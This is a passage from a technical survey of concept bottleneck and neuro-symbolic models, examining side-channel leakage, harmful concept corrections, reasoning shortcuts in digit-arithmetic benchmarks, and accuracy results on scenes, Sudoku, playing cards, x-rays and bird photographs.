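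They conclude that their model relies mainly on its concepts. That needs qualifying on the clothing task, where the concepts allow at most 60% accuracy and the remaining 32 points must come through the side channel. A model can score high on measures of concept use and still depend heavily on other information. When Debot and Marra tried a similar method on faces, it increased independence only where that didn't reduce accuracy, and their own penalty increased it more. On the task of judging whether a face is young, the penalty reduced a linear model's accuracy by just 0.2 points, and large weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair.

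Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that if the concepts are incomplete, even a bottleneck without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems too strong. Given an unknown digit and a 5, a hard bottleneck without the concepts for 0 and 1 might always answer 5, and a user could reconstruct that answer exactly from the concepts and the rule. The concepts can't explain why the true sum was 6. So a strict bottleneck can be wrong more often than a leaky one even when its concepts fully explain its answers.

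### When a correct concept makes the answer worse

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it leaves the concepts and a user's corrections intact, and proposes two conditions for this. The side channel should contain everything about the answer that the concepts lack, and information about each known concept should stay in that concept's own value. In the digit test, a benign side channel would distinguish 0 from 1 and contain nothing about the digits from 2 to 9. To encourage this, training minimises the error in the answer when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones.

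Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, show that these conditions don't make corrections safe. Suppose a model that adds handwritten digits often misreads sloppy 4s as 9s, and its side channel has learned to subtract 5 in those cases, so the sum comes out right. If a user then corrects the 9 to a 4, the side channel still subtracts 5, and the sum is wrong.

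For any concept error rate $p$ below one half, their theorem gives examples in which the second condition holds exactly, the first fails only by the entropy of $p$, and correcting the concept still increases the expected squared error by an arbitrarily large amount. At an error rate of 1%, that entropy is only 0.08 bits. But the harm can be unlimited only if the answers are numbers of unlimited size. When answers are either right or wrong and concept values are hard, correcting a concept that is wrong 1% of the time can turn at most 1% of the answers from right to wrong.

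In practice, a user will check and correct only a few concepts. These partial corrections can increase the model's error, and training for the case where all concepts are correct doesn't reliably prevent this, especially if the concept set is incomplete. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. Training with both objectives substantially reduced the harm and preserved concept and answer accuracy. Designers can therefore make a side channel safer under human correction, but this doesn't make its contents readable.

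### Accurate answers from wrong concepts

A model can also exploit its concepts by activating ones that aren't there. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, use "flexibility" for a model's capacity to improve its answers by departing from what its concepts mean. Their Clarity metric combines three quantities between 0 and 1: sparsity $S$ (the share of concepts that are inactive), precision $P$ (the share of active concepts that are really present) and task accuracy $A$. It is their harmonic mean,

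$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{1/S + 1/P + 1/A}$$

which stays low if any one of them is low. The table compares two of their models on bird photographs with 312 possible attributes. One model took its concept scores from CLIP, which compares images with text, and the other learned them from labels.

| Source of concepts | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.2% | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.33 |
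| Attribute labels | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |

The CLIP model is almost six points more accurate, but it activates about 51 attributes per bird, of which only about eight are correct. The other model activates about eleven attributes, of which about six are correct. Ordinary concept accuracy can hide this difference because most attributes are absent from any given bird, so a model can score highly through correct "no" values. Another CLIP-based model in the study had a concept accuracy of 88.2%, close to the 90.2% of the model with labelled attributes, although its precision was only 0.175.

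Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images each and asked whether the model had probably classified each image correctly. Average trust in a model had a correlation of 0.97 with its Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone. People therefore responded mostly to whether the active concepts were correct. Trust tended to be lower for the more accurate models, so people who see only the concepts may distrust a model that is usually correct.

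Clarity and the Sidechannel Independence Score detect different problems. A concept embedding model that predicts the digits almost perfectly has high precision even if the sum comes entirely from its vectors, so Clarity would not reveal the side channel. A pure bottleneck is fully independent by definition, even if every concept is wrong or its soft values leak the answer.

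## Does a correct answer show that the intended concepts were learned?

A correct answer doesn't show that a model learned the intended concepts. A model can get nearly every sum right while consistently misreading most of the digits, and its task accuracy on familiar combinations doesn't reveal the problem. Unlike leakage, this failure doesn't require hidden information, so it can occur even in a strict bottleneck with hard concept values and the correct rule of addition.

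*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a concept predictor that fits the training answers as well as any predictor could, but whose concepts differ from the true ones. More examples of the same kind don't help, because the model has no errors left to learn from. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that ordinary gradient training therefore can't move the model away from such a solution.

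### Four sums with three readings

MNIST-Half is a small version of digit addition that deliberately allows shortcuts. It uses only the digits 0 to 4, and the training set contains only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Suppose one classifier processes both images, and let $r(d)$ be the digit it outputs for images of $d$. To get all four sums right, it must satisfy

$$r(0) + r(0) = 0, \quad r(0) + r(1) = 1, \quad r(2) + r(3) = 5, \quad r(2) + r(4) = 6$$

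The first two equations force $r(0) = 0$ and $r(1) = 1$. The other two contain three unknowns, so they leave one number $t$ free:

$$r(2) = 2 + t, \qquad r(3) = 3 - t, \qquad r(4) = 4 - t$$

If the classifier can output only 0 to 4, then $t$ can be 0, 1 or 2, which gives three readings of the digits 2, 3 and 4.

| $t$ | Images of 2 | Images of 3 | Images of 4 | Sum for 2 and 3 | Sum for 2 and 4 |
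|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

A classifier that can also output 5 to 9 has three more options: (0, 5, 6), (1, 4, 5) and (5, 0, 1).

Both wrong readings in the table get 0 and 1 right but 2, 3 and 4 wrong, so they are correct on about 41% of MNIST's test images of these five digits. Ignoring order, the digits form eleven pairs that don't occur in training, and both readings give the correct sum for only one of them, 1 + 1, which is an accuracy of about 9%.

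Trained models behave much like this. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) tests an ensemble method meant to make models less confident about ambiguous concepts. With this method, both DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss got 99% of familiar sums right but only 43% of the digits. On new combinations, DeepProbLog got less than 10% of the sums right and the Semantic Loss got 1%.

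### Why full addition has no such ambiguity

Full MNIST-Addition pairs every digit with itself. As in the earlier example of two 3s, the label $2d$ then leaves only $r(d) = d$.

The same reasoning explains which smaller training sets are ambiguous. If a classifier reads one digit too high by $t$, it must read every digit paired with it too low by $t$ to keep the sums correct. The error continues along any chain of training sums, changing sign at each step. A pair of equal digits rules out the error, because $t$ would have to equal $-t$. In MNIST-Half, the pair 0 + 0 fixes the readings of 0 and 1, but no training sum connects them to 2, 3 and 4, so those three remain ambiguous.

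*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts more generally to symmetries in the constraints. When groups of concepts are disconnected, a model can swap concepts within each group independently. The paper also gives an algorithm that adds constraints to eliminate the shortcuts.

A shared classifier isn't strictly necessary to rule out wrong digit readings in full addition. With a separate classifier for each position, the first could add $t$ to every digit and the second could subtract $t$ without changing the sum, but any nonzero $t$ would put some readings outside the range from 0 to 9.

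The main risk comes from a network that processes both images together and outputs two digits. It can read 2 and 3 as 0 and 5, and then 2 and 4 as 3 and 3, because nothing requires it to read the 2 the same way each time. If $n_s$ pairs of digits add up to $s$, the network can read each pair as any of the $n_s$ pairs, which gives $n_s^{n_s}$ possible readings for that sum. Over all nineteen sums, there are about $5 \times 10^{78}$ readings with perfect task accuracy, and only one of them is correct.

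Marconato and colleagues tested this on training data that covered all 100 pairs of digits. They collected 30 models for each method, keeping only those with near-perfect fit. Even with this complete data, when the network processed both images together, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models learned a shortcut, as did 82.9% of those trained with the Semantic Loss and all the Logic Tensor Networks. None of the models did when the design kept the digits separate.

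### Asking only whether the sum is odd

In MNIST-SumParity, a pair of equal digits is no longer informative, because its sum is even whatever the classifier outputs. The answers require only that the classifier give all even digits readings of one parity and all odd digits readings of the other. Each of the ten digits then has five possible readings, and the two parities can also trade places, which gives

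$$2 \times 5^{10} = 19{,}531{,}250$$

readings with perfect task accuracy. The simplest of them reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1.

Bortolotti and colleagues compared this task with ordinary addition. None of their models received digit labels. DeepProbLog was given the rule, while a concept bottleneck model and Deep Symbolic Learning, a system that learns digits and a truth table together, had to learn it. For the models that had to learn the rule, the researchers matched each model's units to the digits as well as they could before scoring, so arbitrary names don't lower the scores. The table shows percentages, and the rule score is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of positive cases the model finds). For the parity rule, guessing would score about 50.

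| Model | Addition: answers | Digits | Rule | Parity: answers | Digits | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98 | 99 | supplied | 99 | 47 | supplied |
| Concept bottleneck | 98 | 99 | 100 | 90 | 21 | 54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 20 | 52 |

All three models learned the digits when they had to add, but not when they only had to determine parity. A model would get a digit accuracy of about 20% if it used just two of its ten symbols, one for even digits and one for odd. Task accuracy hardly reflects the difference in digit accuracy, especially for DeepProbLog, which scored slightly higher on parity than on addition.

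### When the rule can be wrong too

A model that learns its own rule can go wrong in more ways, because its errors in the concepts and in the rule can cancel out. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut. They don't count merely renaming the concepts as a shortcut if the rule uses the new names consistently.

Full addition has no joint shortcuts if one classifier processes both images. If the classifier used the same symbol for 3 and 5, the model would give the same answer for 3 + 4 and 5 + 4, but the labels are 7 and 9. The classifier must therefore use a different symbol for each digit, and the training sums then determine the whole addition table.

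For a parity task with eight digits, Bortolotti and colleagues estimate that there are about 262,000 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and $5 \times 10^{20}$ joint shortcuts when the model also learns the rule. Many of the joint shortcuts differ only in rule entries that the model never uses, but about 4 million remain after these duplicates are removed.

They also designed a test in which a joint shortcut gives wrong answers. The training images showed odd–odd, even–even and odd–even pairs of digits, and the test pairs had an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can fit the training data by reading each digit as 0 if even and 1 if odd, then subtracting the second value from the first. The result is 0 when the digits have the same parity and 1 when an odd digit comes before an even one. For the test pairs it is −1, a result that never occurred in training.

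The table shows F1 scores for the concept bottleneck model's answers. Rule labels give the model the correct answer for combinations of true digits, without images.

| Labels beyond the answers | Familiar pairs | Even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Digits | 0.97 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
| Digits and rule | 0.97 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |

The first model was almost perfect on familiar pairs and almost always wrong on unfamiliar ones. Rule labels alone didn't help because the model's digit units still didn't stand for the digits. Digit labels alone left part of the rule undetermined. The task predictor had a separate weight for each combination of digits, so training on 3 followed by 4 taught it nothing about 4 followed by 3. Even with both kinds of labels, the learned rule scored only 0.69 on the new combinations when given the true digits, so Bortolotti and colleagues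 don't consider it fully recovered.

### Conditions for recovering the concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a model with the best possible fit must have the intended concepts and rule, apart from names and order, under four conditions:

- The input determines its true concepts without ambiguity.
- The true concepts determine the answer.
- The model can't become more confident in an answer by dividing its belief between two concept values that lead to different answers.
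- No deterministic joint shortcut fits the training data.

The last condition matters most, and it can be checked by counting the ways of assigning symbols to concepts and answers to symbols that give the right answer for every training combination. For MNIST-Addition, the only such assignments are renamings of the true solution, but for parity, far too many others also fit.

The theorem assumes a perfect fit, which training may not reach. The concept bottleneck in the addition experiment used a small entropy term, which affects how the model spreads its predictions over the ten digit units. Without this term, the model still got 98% of sums right, but digit accuracy fell from 99% to 80% and the accuracy of the learned rule fell from 100% to 42%. So even on a task without joint shortcuts, accurate answers don't guarantee that the model learned the intended concepts.

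### Do the usual remedies work?

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rule, the range of training combinations, the training objective and the design of the concept predictor. Each suggests a remedy, and they tested several on MNIST-EvenOdd, an addition task whose training data includes only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give a simple example of how such a task can go wrong. If the only training pairs are 0 + 6 and 2 + 8, a classifier can get every sum right while misreading every digit, by reading both 0 and 6 as 3 and both 2 and 8 as 5.

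Marconato and colleagues compared three remedies:

- Reconstruction asks the model to redraw the images from its predicted digits and some extra numbers for handwriting style. This discourages it from merging different digits.
- An entropy term encourages it to use all ten digits about equally often.
- Partial labels identify the images of two digits, 4 and 9.

The concept predictor processed each digit separately in every case. Each cell gives the F1 score for answers, then for digits, in percent.

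| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Partial labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy and partial labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

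Without a remedy, the models misread almost every digit, which is much worse than guessing. With the Semantic Loss, the answer score is about 99% in every row, while the digit score ranges from 0.1% to 47.2%. Task accuracy is therefore almost no help in choosing between these versions.

Labels for 4 and 9 did little by themselves. The Semantic Loss model's digit score of 21.5% is roughly what it would get by learning only the two labelled digits, and DeepProbLog evidently failed to learn even those. In principle the labels should help a great deal, because once a classifier reads 4 correctly, the training sums determine the digits paired with 4, then the digits paired with those, and so on. But training can settle on a wrong reading before the labels have much influence, which may be why combinations of remedies did so much better.

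Bortolotti and colleagues found less benefit when the model also had to learn the rule. On the parity task, digit labels improved every measure, but reconstruction and the entropy term did not improve the quality of the concepts or the rule. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to give altered copies of an image the same concepts, reduced the merging of different digits, though ten distinct symbols can still stand for the wrong digits.

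Adding a second task with the same concepts can work better. If two digits add up to 5, they could be 0 and 5, 1 and 4, or 2 and 3. If their product is also 6, they must be 2 and 3. In an experiment with three digit pairs, Marconato and colleagues found that all three methods had digit scores of 0% when trained on sums and between 38% and 78% when trained on products. Training on both raised the scores to at least 98%. This approach needs no digit labels, but it needs another task that depends on the same concepts in a different way.

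### One labelled image per digit

Andolfi and Giunchiglia changed how the concept predictor uses labels. Their network converts each image into a list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in space. The labelled images of a digit determine its prototype, the average of their points. The probability that a new image shows a given digit depends on its squared distance from each prototype:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert z - m_{c'} \rVert^2}}$$

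Here $z$ is the point for the new image and $m_c$ is the prototype for digit $c$. If $z$ is at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for the digit 3 and a squared distance of 3 from the prototype for the digit 8, and the other prototypes are far away, the model assigns the digit 3 a probability of about 88%.

Training still uses the sums to correct the network, but each correction also depends on how close an image is to the prototypes. In an ordinary network, an unlabelled image affects training only through its sum, so the labelled images can lose influence as more unlabelled ones are added.

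The researchers labelled one randomly chosen image of each digit in MNIST-EvenOdd. For comparison, they pretrained ordinary networks on the same ten images plus more than 150 altered copies. The table shows digit accuracy in percent.

| Method | No digit labels | Pretraining on labelled images | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | 13 | 51 | 95 |
| Semantic Loss | 8 | 52 | 98 |
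| DeepProbLog | 8 | 64 | 97 |

The same ten labels therefore helped far more as prototypes than as ordinary training examples. The pretrained models also had a spread of 22 to 25 points across runs, compared with 1 to 3 for the prototype models. The Semantic Loss gained the most, as no combination of earlier remedies had raised its digit score above 62%.

The method relies on images of the same digit clustering around one prototype, a mild assumption for MNIST. It can handle digits with no labelled image by placing their prototypes at random among the known ones, but it becomes less accurate as more digits lack labels.

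### Adding sums to MNIST-Half

Takemura and Inoue tried to remove the ambiguity in MNIST-Half by adding as many as three sums and their training pairs. They measured digit accuracy on the digits 0 to 4. One version of NeurASP listed the permitted digit pairs, while the other used a general arithmetic rule. Their own system, the matrix method, represents logical rules as matrices.

| Model | Original four sums | Plus 0 + 2 | Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | Plus all three |
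|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, listed pairs | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, arithmetic rule | 41.0 | 41.1 | 91.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 is logically enough to remove the last shortcut, because it determines the reading of 2, and the original sums then determine the readings of 3 and 4. The first version of NeurASP improved as this predicts. Until it was given another sum, the second version stayed at 41%, the accuracy of a model that reads only the 0s and 1s correctly. Removing the last shortcut from a task therefore doesn't ensure that training finds the right solution.

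The models in the two lowest rows probably failed to learn the sums at all. Any reading of the digits that fits the original sums gets the 0s and 1s right, so it scores at least 41%. Logic Tensor Networks scored 19.1%, which is what a model would score if it gave the same digit for every image. DeepProbLog scored 0.2%, which also conflicts with its 43% in the BEARS experiment. Takemura and Inoue instead interpret the results as models struggling to escape shortcuts. Accuracy on the sums would show which explanation is right, but they report only digit accuracy.

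The results also don't isolate the effect of the extra sums. The rules printed for the matrix method allow only the pair 2 and 3 for a sum of 5, which comes close to labelling the digits.

Another experiment by Takemura and Inoue shows how a model can satisfy a rule without learning from it. They replaced all labels for the digit 6 with the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A model can satisfy this rule by never classifying a turned image as a 9. The model trained with the Semantic Loss did this and recognised none of the 6s. DeepProbLog also missed every 6, although it got 87.2% of all digits right. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of the 6s and DeepStochLog 97.7%.

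### Sums compared with products

Even without a systematic shortcut, a model can sometimes get the right answer from wrong digits. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained models on sums and on products, with ten random seeds for each task. Every model used one digit classifier for both images and learned from 6,000 random pairs without digit labels. The test set had 20 examples of each of the 100 digit pairs, giving 20,000 predictions per task over the ten seeds.

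| Task | Both digits right | Wrong digits, right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19,353 | 0 | 647 |
| Product | 19,398 | 94 | 508 |

In all 94 cases, the true product was 0. If one digit is 0, the other doesn't affect the product, so a model that misclassifies the 7 in 0 × 7 as a 2 still gives the right answer. With a sum or a nonzero product, one misclassified digit changes the answer unless the model also misclassifies the other digit in a way that offsets the error.

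Training also has little reason to correct such errors. The model computes the probability of a zero product as

$$p(0) = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the first and second digits are 0. If $p_1$ is 0.99, raising $p_2$ from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the result only from 0.991 to 0.999.

Xu calls all 94 cases reasoning shortcuts, but they are much milder than the ones in MNIST-Half. The product of two equal digits determines the digit, just as their sum does, so no consistent misreading would give correct answers on the full training set. The models had learned the digits well and made occasional mistakes that left the answer correct. Xu estimates that independent reading errors would produce 6.2 such cases per seed, compared with the 9.4 observed, so these errors could account for about two thirds of the cases.

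Two more tests support the explanation based on zero. When Xu renamed the digits so that 7 played the role of zero, all 33 cases occurred at 7. With a separate classifier for each image, there were 101 cases for products, all at zero. There was only one for sums, in which the model read 2 and 7 as 7 and 2.

### How many concept labels are enough?

Labelling every concept in every training example removes the ambiguity in the concepts if the examples cover all combinations, but it requires many labels. The training set in Bortolotti and colleagues' addition experiment has 42,000 pairs, so full labelling would take 84,000 digit labels, compared with ten for the prototype method. In the parity experiment, full digit labels slightly lowered the score on familiar pairs, from 0.99 to 0.97, and the model remained unreliable on new combinations until it received rule labels too.

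Extra labels help only if they address the cause of the errors. Xu labelled the digits in a quarter of the training pairs whose product was zero. There were 101 hidden errors with these labels and 94 without them. This is a single test, but the result makes sense if the classifier already reads digits well and most of the remaining errors are ordinary mistakes.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has learned the intended concepts. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* notes that models with shortcuts can be confident about wrong concepts. Labels can reveal a systematic shortcut, and checking for one takes far fewer of them than full training does. A wrong reading in MNIST-Half misclassifies about 59% of images, so the chance that ten randomly chosen labelled images would include none of the misclassified ones is about 1 in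 7,000. Ten labelled images would usually not reveal Xu's hidden errors, which affected about 2.5% of the pairs with a product of zero.

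## Does the pattern hold outside digit arithmetic?

The pattern from digit addition mostly holds elsewhere. Concept-based models keep their accuracy on other compositional tasks when the concepts determine the answer, and they lose the most on ordinary photographs, where the concepts leave out relevant information. The evidence is less complete than for addition, because several studies include no end-to-end network for comparison and few closely match the two kinds of model.

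### Questions about synthetic scenes

CLEVR is a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, with about ten questions per picture. *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (2022) gives the example "How many large things are either cyan metallic cylinders or yellow blocks?" CLEVR's creators generated every question from a small program. They also tried to keep biases out of the data, because they suspected that some systems exploited such biases instead of reasoning about the picture.

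*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018) divides the task between two neural networks and a piece of ordinary software. One network turns the picture into a list of objects, the other turns the question into a program, and the software runs the program on the list. Suppose the first network finds these objects:

| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | large | cyan | metal | cylinder |
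| B | small | cyan | metal | cylinder |
| C | large | yellow | rubber | block |
| D | large | red | metal | sphere |

A program for the example question could then run as follows.

1. Select the cyan metal cylinders, which gives A and B.
2. Select the yellow blocks, which gives C.
3. Join the two selections, which gives A, B and C.
4. Keep the large objects, which leaves A and C.
5. Count them. The answer is 2.

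If the network misclassifies the material of A, the answer drops to 1, but if it misclassifies the colour of D as brown, the answer stays the same. A mistake in the program can also make the answer wrong. For example, if step 3 takes the overlap of the two selections instead of joining them, the answer is 0.

Koh and colleagues classify this system as a concept bottleneck. Its concepts cover everything needed to answer the questions, because the questions ask only about properties in the scene description that comes with each picture. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from misreading the objects or the questions.

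For digit addition, people give DeepProbLog one rule that fits every example. Each CLEVR question needs its own rule, so the designers supply steps such as selecting and counting, and the model learns to combine them into a program. *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* (2020) gives its model a dictionary that links "how many" to counting and "red" to selecting red objects, along with a grammar that rejects programs whose steps don't fit together. The model trains without the correct programs, on about 700,000 questions about 70,000 pictures.

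Earlier work on CLEVR also involved a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability. According to *Transparency by Design* (2018), an early system that assembled a chain of small neural modules for each question did poorly on CLEVR, and a later version fixed the accuracy but lost the transparency. The 2018 design made each module pass on an attention mask, a map of the image regions that matter at that step. It set a new state of the art at the time, so a more readable design no longer meant lower accuracy on CLEVR. However, a mask is a weaker explanation than a list of objects, because it can show that the model picked out two objects without naming the properties it recognised in them.

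### Visual Sudoku

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* also trained models to classify 4×4 Sudoku grids made of digit images as valid or invalid. It measures average precision, which is higher when a model ranks valid grids above invalid ones. A model that gives every grid the same score has an average precision equal to the share of valid grids, which appears to be 50% here.

| Model | Average precision | Training time |
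|---|---|---|
| Rule built in, probabilistic | 99.71 | 54 s |
| Rule built in, Gödel logic | 99.23 | 44 s |
| Rule built in, Łukasiewicz logic | 50.00 | 9 s |
| Rule used only in training, best version | 58.30 | 41 s |
| Neural baseline | 52.71 | 1.8 s |

The 47-point gap is far larger than the one for single-digit addition, and the task is much harder to learn from examples. Of the about 4.3 billion ways to fill a 4×4 grid with four digits, only 288 are valid. Changing any one digit of a valid grid makes it invalid, because every row must contain all four digits, so two nearly identical grids can have opposite answers.

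The baseline trained for less than two seconds, because training ended once the validation error stopped improving. It evidently never started to learn the task, and a longer run or a different stopping rule might have changed that. Still, Pryor and colleagues' network failed at the same kind of puzzle even when it received the correct digits, so learning the rule is hard even without having to read the images.

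A near-perfect score doesn't show that the rule-based model reads the digits correctly. Swapping every 1 with every 2, or renaming the digits in any other way, leaves a valid grid valid, so 4! = 24 readings of the four digits fit the training answers equally well. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* attributes the failure of one of its versions, which ended up giving every image the same scores, to this symmetry. A model that learns one of the 23 wrong readings classifies every grid correctly but gives the user the wrong digits.

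### Playing cards

MNIST digits are easy to read, so they are a poor test of compositional tasks where perception is hard. Rader and Russo (2026), in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching*, replaced them with photographs of playing cards, which have 52 possible values instead of ten. In the "card sum" task, each card's number is its rank (2 to 14) plus 0, 13, 26 or 39 for its suit, so no two cards share a number. The model is given two to four cards and learns only from their total. It uses NeurASP, which has the rule for computing the total built in.

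The last column of the table shows what the accuracy would be if misread cards were the only source of error and the errors were independent.

| Cards | Totals right | Cards right | Predicted from cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 ± 1.8 | 98 ± 0.9 | 96 |
| 3 | 83 ± 6.7 | 94 ± 2.6 | 83 |
| 4 | 60 ± 9.1 | 86 ± 4.3 | 55 |

Perception errors cause nearly all of the loss, as they do for long numbers. But here the model also reads single cards less accurately as the number of cards increases, although the photographs are no harder. This is because the total is a weaker label when more combinations of cards fit it. On average, 27 pairs of cards fit a given total, compared with about 950 sets of three and 40,000 sets of four. Rader and Russo point out that the model can reduce its training error by moving towards any of these combinations, which produces many poor solutions where training can get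 stuck. This also explains why results vary so much between runs.

In a second task, "card prodsum", each card's value is its rank multiplied by 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on its suit. The 3 of clubs and the 2 of spades are both worth 6, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the total. With two cards, the model got 98% of totals right but identified only 67% of cards correctly.

That 67% is almost exactly what the arithmetic predicts. The 52 cards have only 34 different numbers. If a model learns each card's number but chooses arbitrarily among the cards that share it, it will on average get one card right for each number, and

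$$\frac{34}{52} \approx 65\%$$

The results for three cards (66%) and four cards (58%) are also close, and ordinary misreadings probably account for the lower score. With four cards, the model got 74% of the prodsum totals right, compared with 60% of the card sums. It did better on prodsum, even though its concepts are less trustworthy there, because telling 34 numbers apart is easier than telling 52 cards apart.

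Rader and Russo didn't train an ordinary end-to-end classifier on the cards, so these results show where a neuro-symbolic model loses accuracy but not whether a black box would lose less. They did test Embed2Sym, which trains an end-to-end network first and then sorts its internal representations into clusters that it matches to concepts. It did as well as NeurASP on MNIST-Addition but ran out of time on the cards, because there are 52! ways to match 52 clusters to 52 cards. NeurASP needed almost 18 hours for four cards, and the original implementation would have taken more than 100 days.

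### X-rays and birds

In 2020, Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary end-to-end network and, unlike the digit studies, a second network with the concept labels as an extra target. For x-rays, the table shows the root mean square error in the arthritis grade, which runs from 0 to 3. For birds, it shows the share of photographs assigned the wrong species.

| Model | X-ray error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
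| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| End-to-end with concepts as an extra target | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck does not hurt performance on x-rays. On birds, it lowers accuracy by 3.7 points with joint training and by about 8 with the stricter schemes, compared with the network trained with the same labels. The joint model is only 2.4 points less accurate than the ordinary network.

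The results probably differ because radiologists use the ten clinical findings directly when they assign the arthritis grade, so the concepts contain most of the information needed to predict it, whereas bird species aren't defined by the 112 attributes used as concepts. The task predictor doesn't seem to be a problem on x-rays, since replacing its small neural network with a linear layer left accuracy about the same. Most of the remaining error comes from identifying the findings in the image. Correcting just two findings per x-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

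With concept labels, the sequential bottleneck also needed only about a quarter of the x-rays to match the end-to-end network trained on all of them. When the researchers pasted the birds onto backgrounds that didn't match the ones in training, the end-to-end network had a species error rate of 62.7%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottlenecks. Each attribute occurs in many species and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor predictor of the attribute.

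### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

The small gap on birds is misleading because the bottlenecks use more information than their concepts are supposed to contain. Saralajew and colleagues found that the attributes recorded for a photograph identify its species only 37.5% of the time, and they also traced the source of the remaining accuracy.

They first tested whether the concept scores alone could account for the answers. A jointly trained bottleneck identified 72.6% of species, and a simple classifier that saw only its concept scores identified 69.0%. For a concept embedding model, the figures were 76.9% and 69.7%, so at least some of its accuracy came from its vectors. Rounding the bottleneck's scores to yes or no barely changed the classifier's accuracy (68.5%), because all birds of a species share one list of labels, and the pattern of yes and no can itself identify the species.

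Next, they limited how much of the photograph each concept detector could use. The last column shows how well a simple classifier identified the species from the resulting scores.

| What a detector can use | Concepts right | Species identified |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

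With 33-pixel patches, the concepts are still fairly accurate, but species accuracy falls by 29 points. A "striped wing" detector that can use the whole bird can recognise the species and infer the stripes. But part of the drop occurs because small patches make shapes and patterns harder to see, and because the patch-based networks differ from the original in other ways. Training the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species raised species accuracy to 55% but cut concept accuracy to 70.6%, which shows directly that training for species can make the concepts less accurate.

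Even with small patches, a detector can still use the wrong part of the bird. When all photographs of a species shared the same labels, detectors for body, wing and tail attributes mostly responded to the head, the most distinctive part. Labeling each photograph individually reduced this bias. In another test, blurring the part that a concept describes lowered the concept embedding model's score for that concept by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed its predicted species in 19% of cases.

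Missing concepts are therefore the main source of lost accuracy on birds, though most of that loss doesn't show up in current models' accuracy. A bottleneck that used only visible attributes would probably identify around 40% of species, while Koh and colleagues' end-to-end network identified more than 80%.

### Concepts from vision-language models

Many newer bottlenecks need no human concept labels. A language model writes a list of descriptive phrases, and a pretrained vision-language model, such as CLIP, scores how well each phrase matches an image. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* shows that the most common version of this design barely depends on the phrases. Such a model computes the concept scores from image features $z$ with one linear layer, $W_c$, and the answer from the scores with another, $W_f$:

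$$W_f (W_c\, z) = (W_f W_c)\, z$$

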